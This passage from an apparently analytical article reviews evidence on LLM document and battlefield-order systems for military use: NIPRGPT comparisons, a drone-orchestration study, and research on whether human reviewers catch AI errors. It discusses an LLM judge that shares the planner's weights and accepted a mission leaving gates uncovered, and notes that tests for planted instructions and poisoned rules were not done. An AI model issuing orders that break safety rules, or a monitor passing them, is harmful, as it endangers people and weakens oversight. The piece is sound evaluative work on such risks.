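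Mahawar and colleagues scored their chatbot's answers to other questions and compared them with those of NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot. On 10 questions about the same manual, their chatbot had 88 percent of NIPRGPT's accuracy and was 18 times as fast. On 12 questions about another publication, it had 256 percent of NIPRGPT's accuracy. That ratio does not show whether the chatbot was good enough to use, because it could result from scores of 92 percent and 36 percent or from scores of 23 percent and 9 percent.

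The abstract also reports that the chatbot had 16 times the "overall utility" of NIPRGPT in the first comparison, a figure calculated by multiplying relative accuracy by relative speed. By that measure, a chatbot that was half as accurate but 100 times as fast would be 50 times as useful. Repeating the comparison is no longer practical. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reported that the Air Force would close NIPRGPT on 31 December and replace it with GenAI.mil, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) confirmed in January that NIPRGPT was being phased out.

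### Orders for simulated battlefield devices

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, tested a system that turns commands into orders for drones, ground vehicles and robots. In a simulated checkpoint with four gates, software received a command such as "Move the drone to the east gate" and retrieved the three rules most similar to it from a set of 30. A small language model then wrote the orders. The same model, with a different prompt, judged whether the orders obeyed the rules and whether the mission succeeded.

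Four models each received ten commands. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten, both according to the judge and under a strict check that every required action took place and no rule was broken. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on eight by the judge's count and seven under the strict check. Qwen 2.5 7B did worst, failing every scenario with unknown vehicles, several events at once or a forbidden command.

Ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. A judge that shares the planner's weights is also likely to share its misunderstandings. The judge's standard was also looser than the rules. Solanki and colleagues explain that it could accept a mission that sent every device to the east gate and left the other gates uncovered.

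The command "Send all assets to the east gate immediately" was the only one of the ten that explicitly tested a forbidden request. At least four of the 30 rules apply to it. They require a device at every gate, prohibit moving everything without a confirmed threat, discourage movements that leave gates uncovered, and prevent an operator from overriding safety rules. The search returned only three rules, so it had to omit at least one of these.

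The paper concludes that the safeguards and the judge significantly improve reliability, but it includes no run without them for comparison. The researchers left tests of planted instructions, poisoned rules and real devices for future work. The study shows that small models running on a machine without a graphics processor can turn some commands into valid orders, but it offers very little evidence about how often they would give dangerous orders.

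### Whether people check the answers

Official guidance makes users responsible for catching the errors that remain. Under one U.S. Marine Corps document, users must "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine writers, told Stenson that people would review every line a model produces. Such checks reduce errors only if people look at the sources.

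In experiments, most people don't check citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 online participants ask a chatbot their own questions. Those who received cited answers checked a citation for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10 percent. A check meant only moving the mouse over the citation to see its web address. Even if every check had exposed every error in an answer, checking 10 percent of answers would reduce a 5 percent error rate only to 4.5 percent.

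Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references but clicked on only about 12 percent of them. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. The sample is tiny, but the results are consistent with those of the larger study.

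Citations can also raise trust without being read. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 Americans in which reference links increased trust by a similar amount whether the links were valid or invented. Ding and colleagues also found that adding citations made people trust answers more, though random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. The added trust is a hazard if the citations are wrong, although people sometimes notice bad sources.

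Participants in these studies had little reason to care whether an answer was right, unlike an officer who must sign the plan. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice.

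This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers, and the task was a hypothetical one in a 12-minute survey. It also didn't require anyone to check a paragraph of fluent prose against a manual. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a document system may therefore make its users less likely to notice the remaining errors.

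Reviewers can also reject correct information. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

### What to show a reviewer, and how long to allow

The form of the evidence affects how well people check AI answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge AI answers about three articles on endangered animals. About 30 percent of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had three retrieved passages, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

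People given passages worked faster than those given the full article and were about as accurate. People given explanations also saved time but accepted more wrong answers. The full article may have been better for complex answers. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which explanations similarly increased reliance, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. A document system should therefore put the cited passage beside each claim, with a link to the whole document, and leave out any argument the model makes for its own answer.

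Time pressure makes checking worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment with 28 participants, an index of reliance on AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when participants had to hurry. More experienced participants relied on the advice less. Participants in a study of *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool that links claims in an answer to evidence in research papers, had about 20 minutes for their tasks. Over half named lack of time as a barrier, and one said they had "depended on the AI more" because of it.

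A staff officer could have to check a 20-page summary. At ten claims per page, it would contain 200 claims, and checking them at two minutes each would take almost seven hours. If the commander needs the summary in one hour, the officer can check about 30.

An acceptance test should include the staff who review the system's answers. The tester gives them a batch of answers with a realistic number of planted errors and as much time as they would have during operations, then counts the errors they catch. If 5 percent of the system's answers are wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of those errors, 2 percent of all answers will still be wrong after review. Some of the planted errors should be missing exceptions and superseded rules, because reviewers can't detect these by opening the citation.

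### Uses the evidence can support

No test of the three military systems above used more than 17 questions, so a headquarters cannot rely on their published scores. It can still allow low-risk uses after a modest test of its own.

| Use | Evidence needed first | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Finding documents, with passages displayed | Recall on users' own questions | Reasonable after a local test |
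| Cited answers on leave, pay or recruiting waivers | A few hundred questions, including superseded rules | Reasonable for a narrow collection if an office can correct mistakes |
| Drafting intelligence summaries | Scoring by claim, seeded forgeries and a timed review test | Unproven, so staff must check each claim they use |
| Rules on when troops may fire | A test of every exception and local order | Display the full text only, with exceptions attached |
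| Input for a strike decision | Very low error rates on current reports, including deception | No published evidence supports it |

Errors are tolerable in the first two uses because someone can notice and correct them later. A summary is riskier because later plans may build on it, and the share of errors that reviewers catch matters as much as the model's accuracy.

A commander deciding on a strike might reasonably demand fewer than one wrong answer in 1,000. To show that it meets this standard, the system would have to answer 2,995 questions without an error, all drawn from the kind of reports it would hold at the time of the strike. Those reports change hourly, and some may be enemy deceptions designed to influence that decision, so a test run a month earlier could not establish the error rate. An analyst could still use the system to find reports on a building, as long as they read the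 reports in full and confirm the building's status from the current no-strike list and a separate source.
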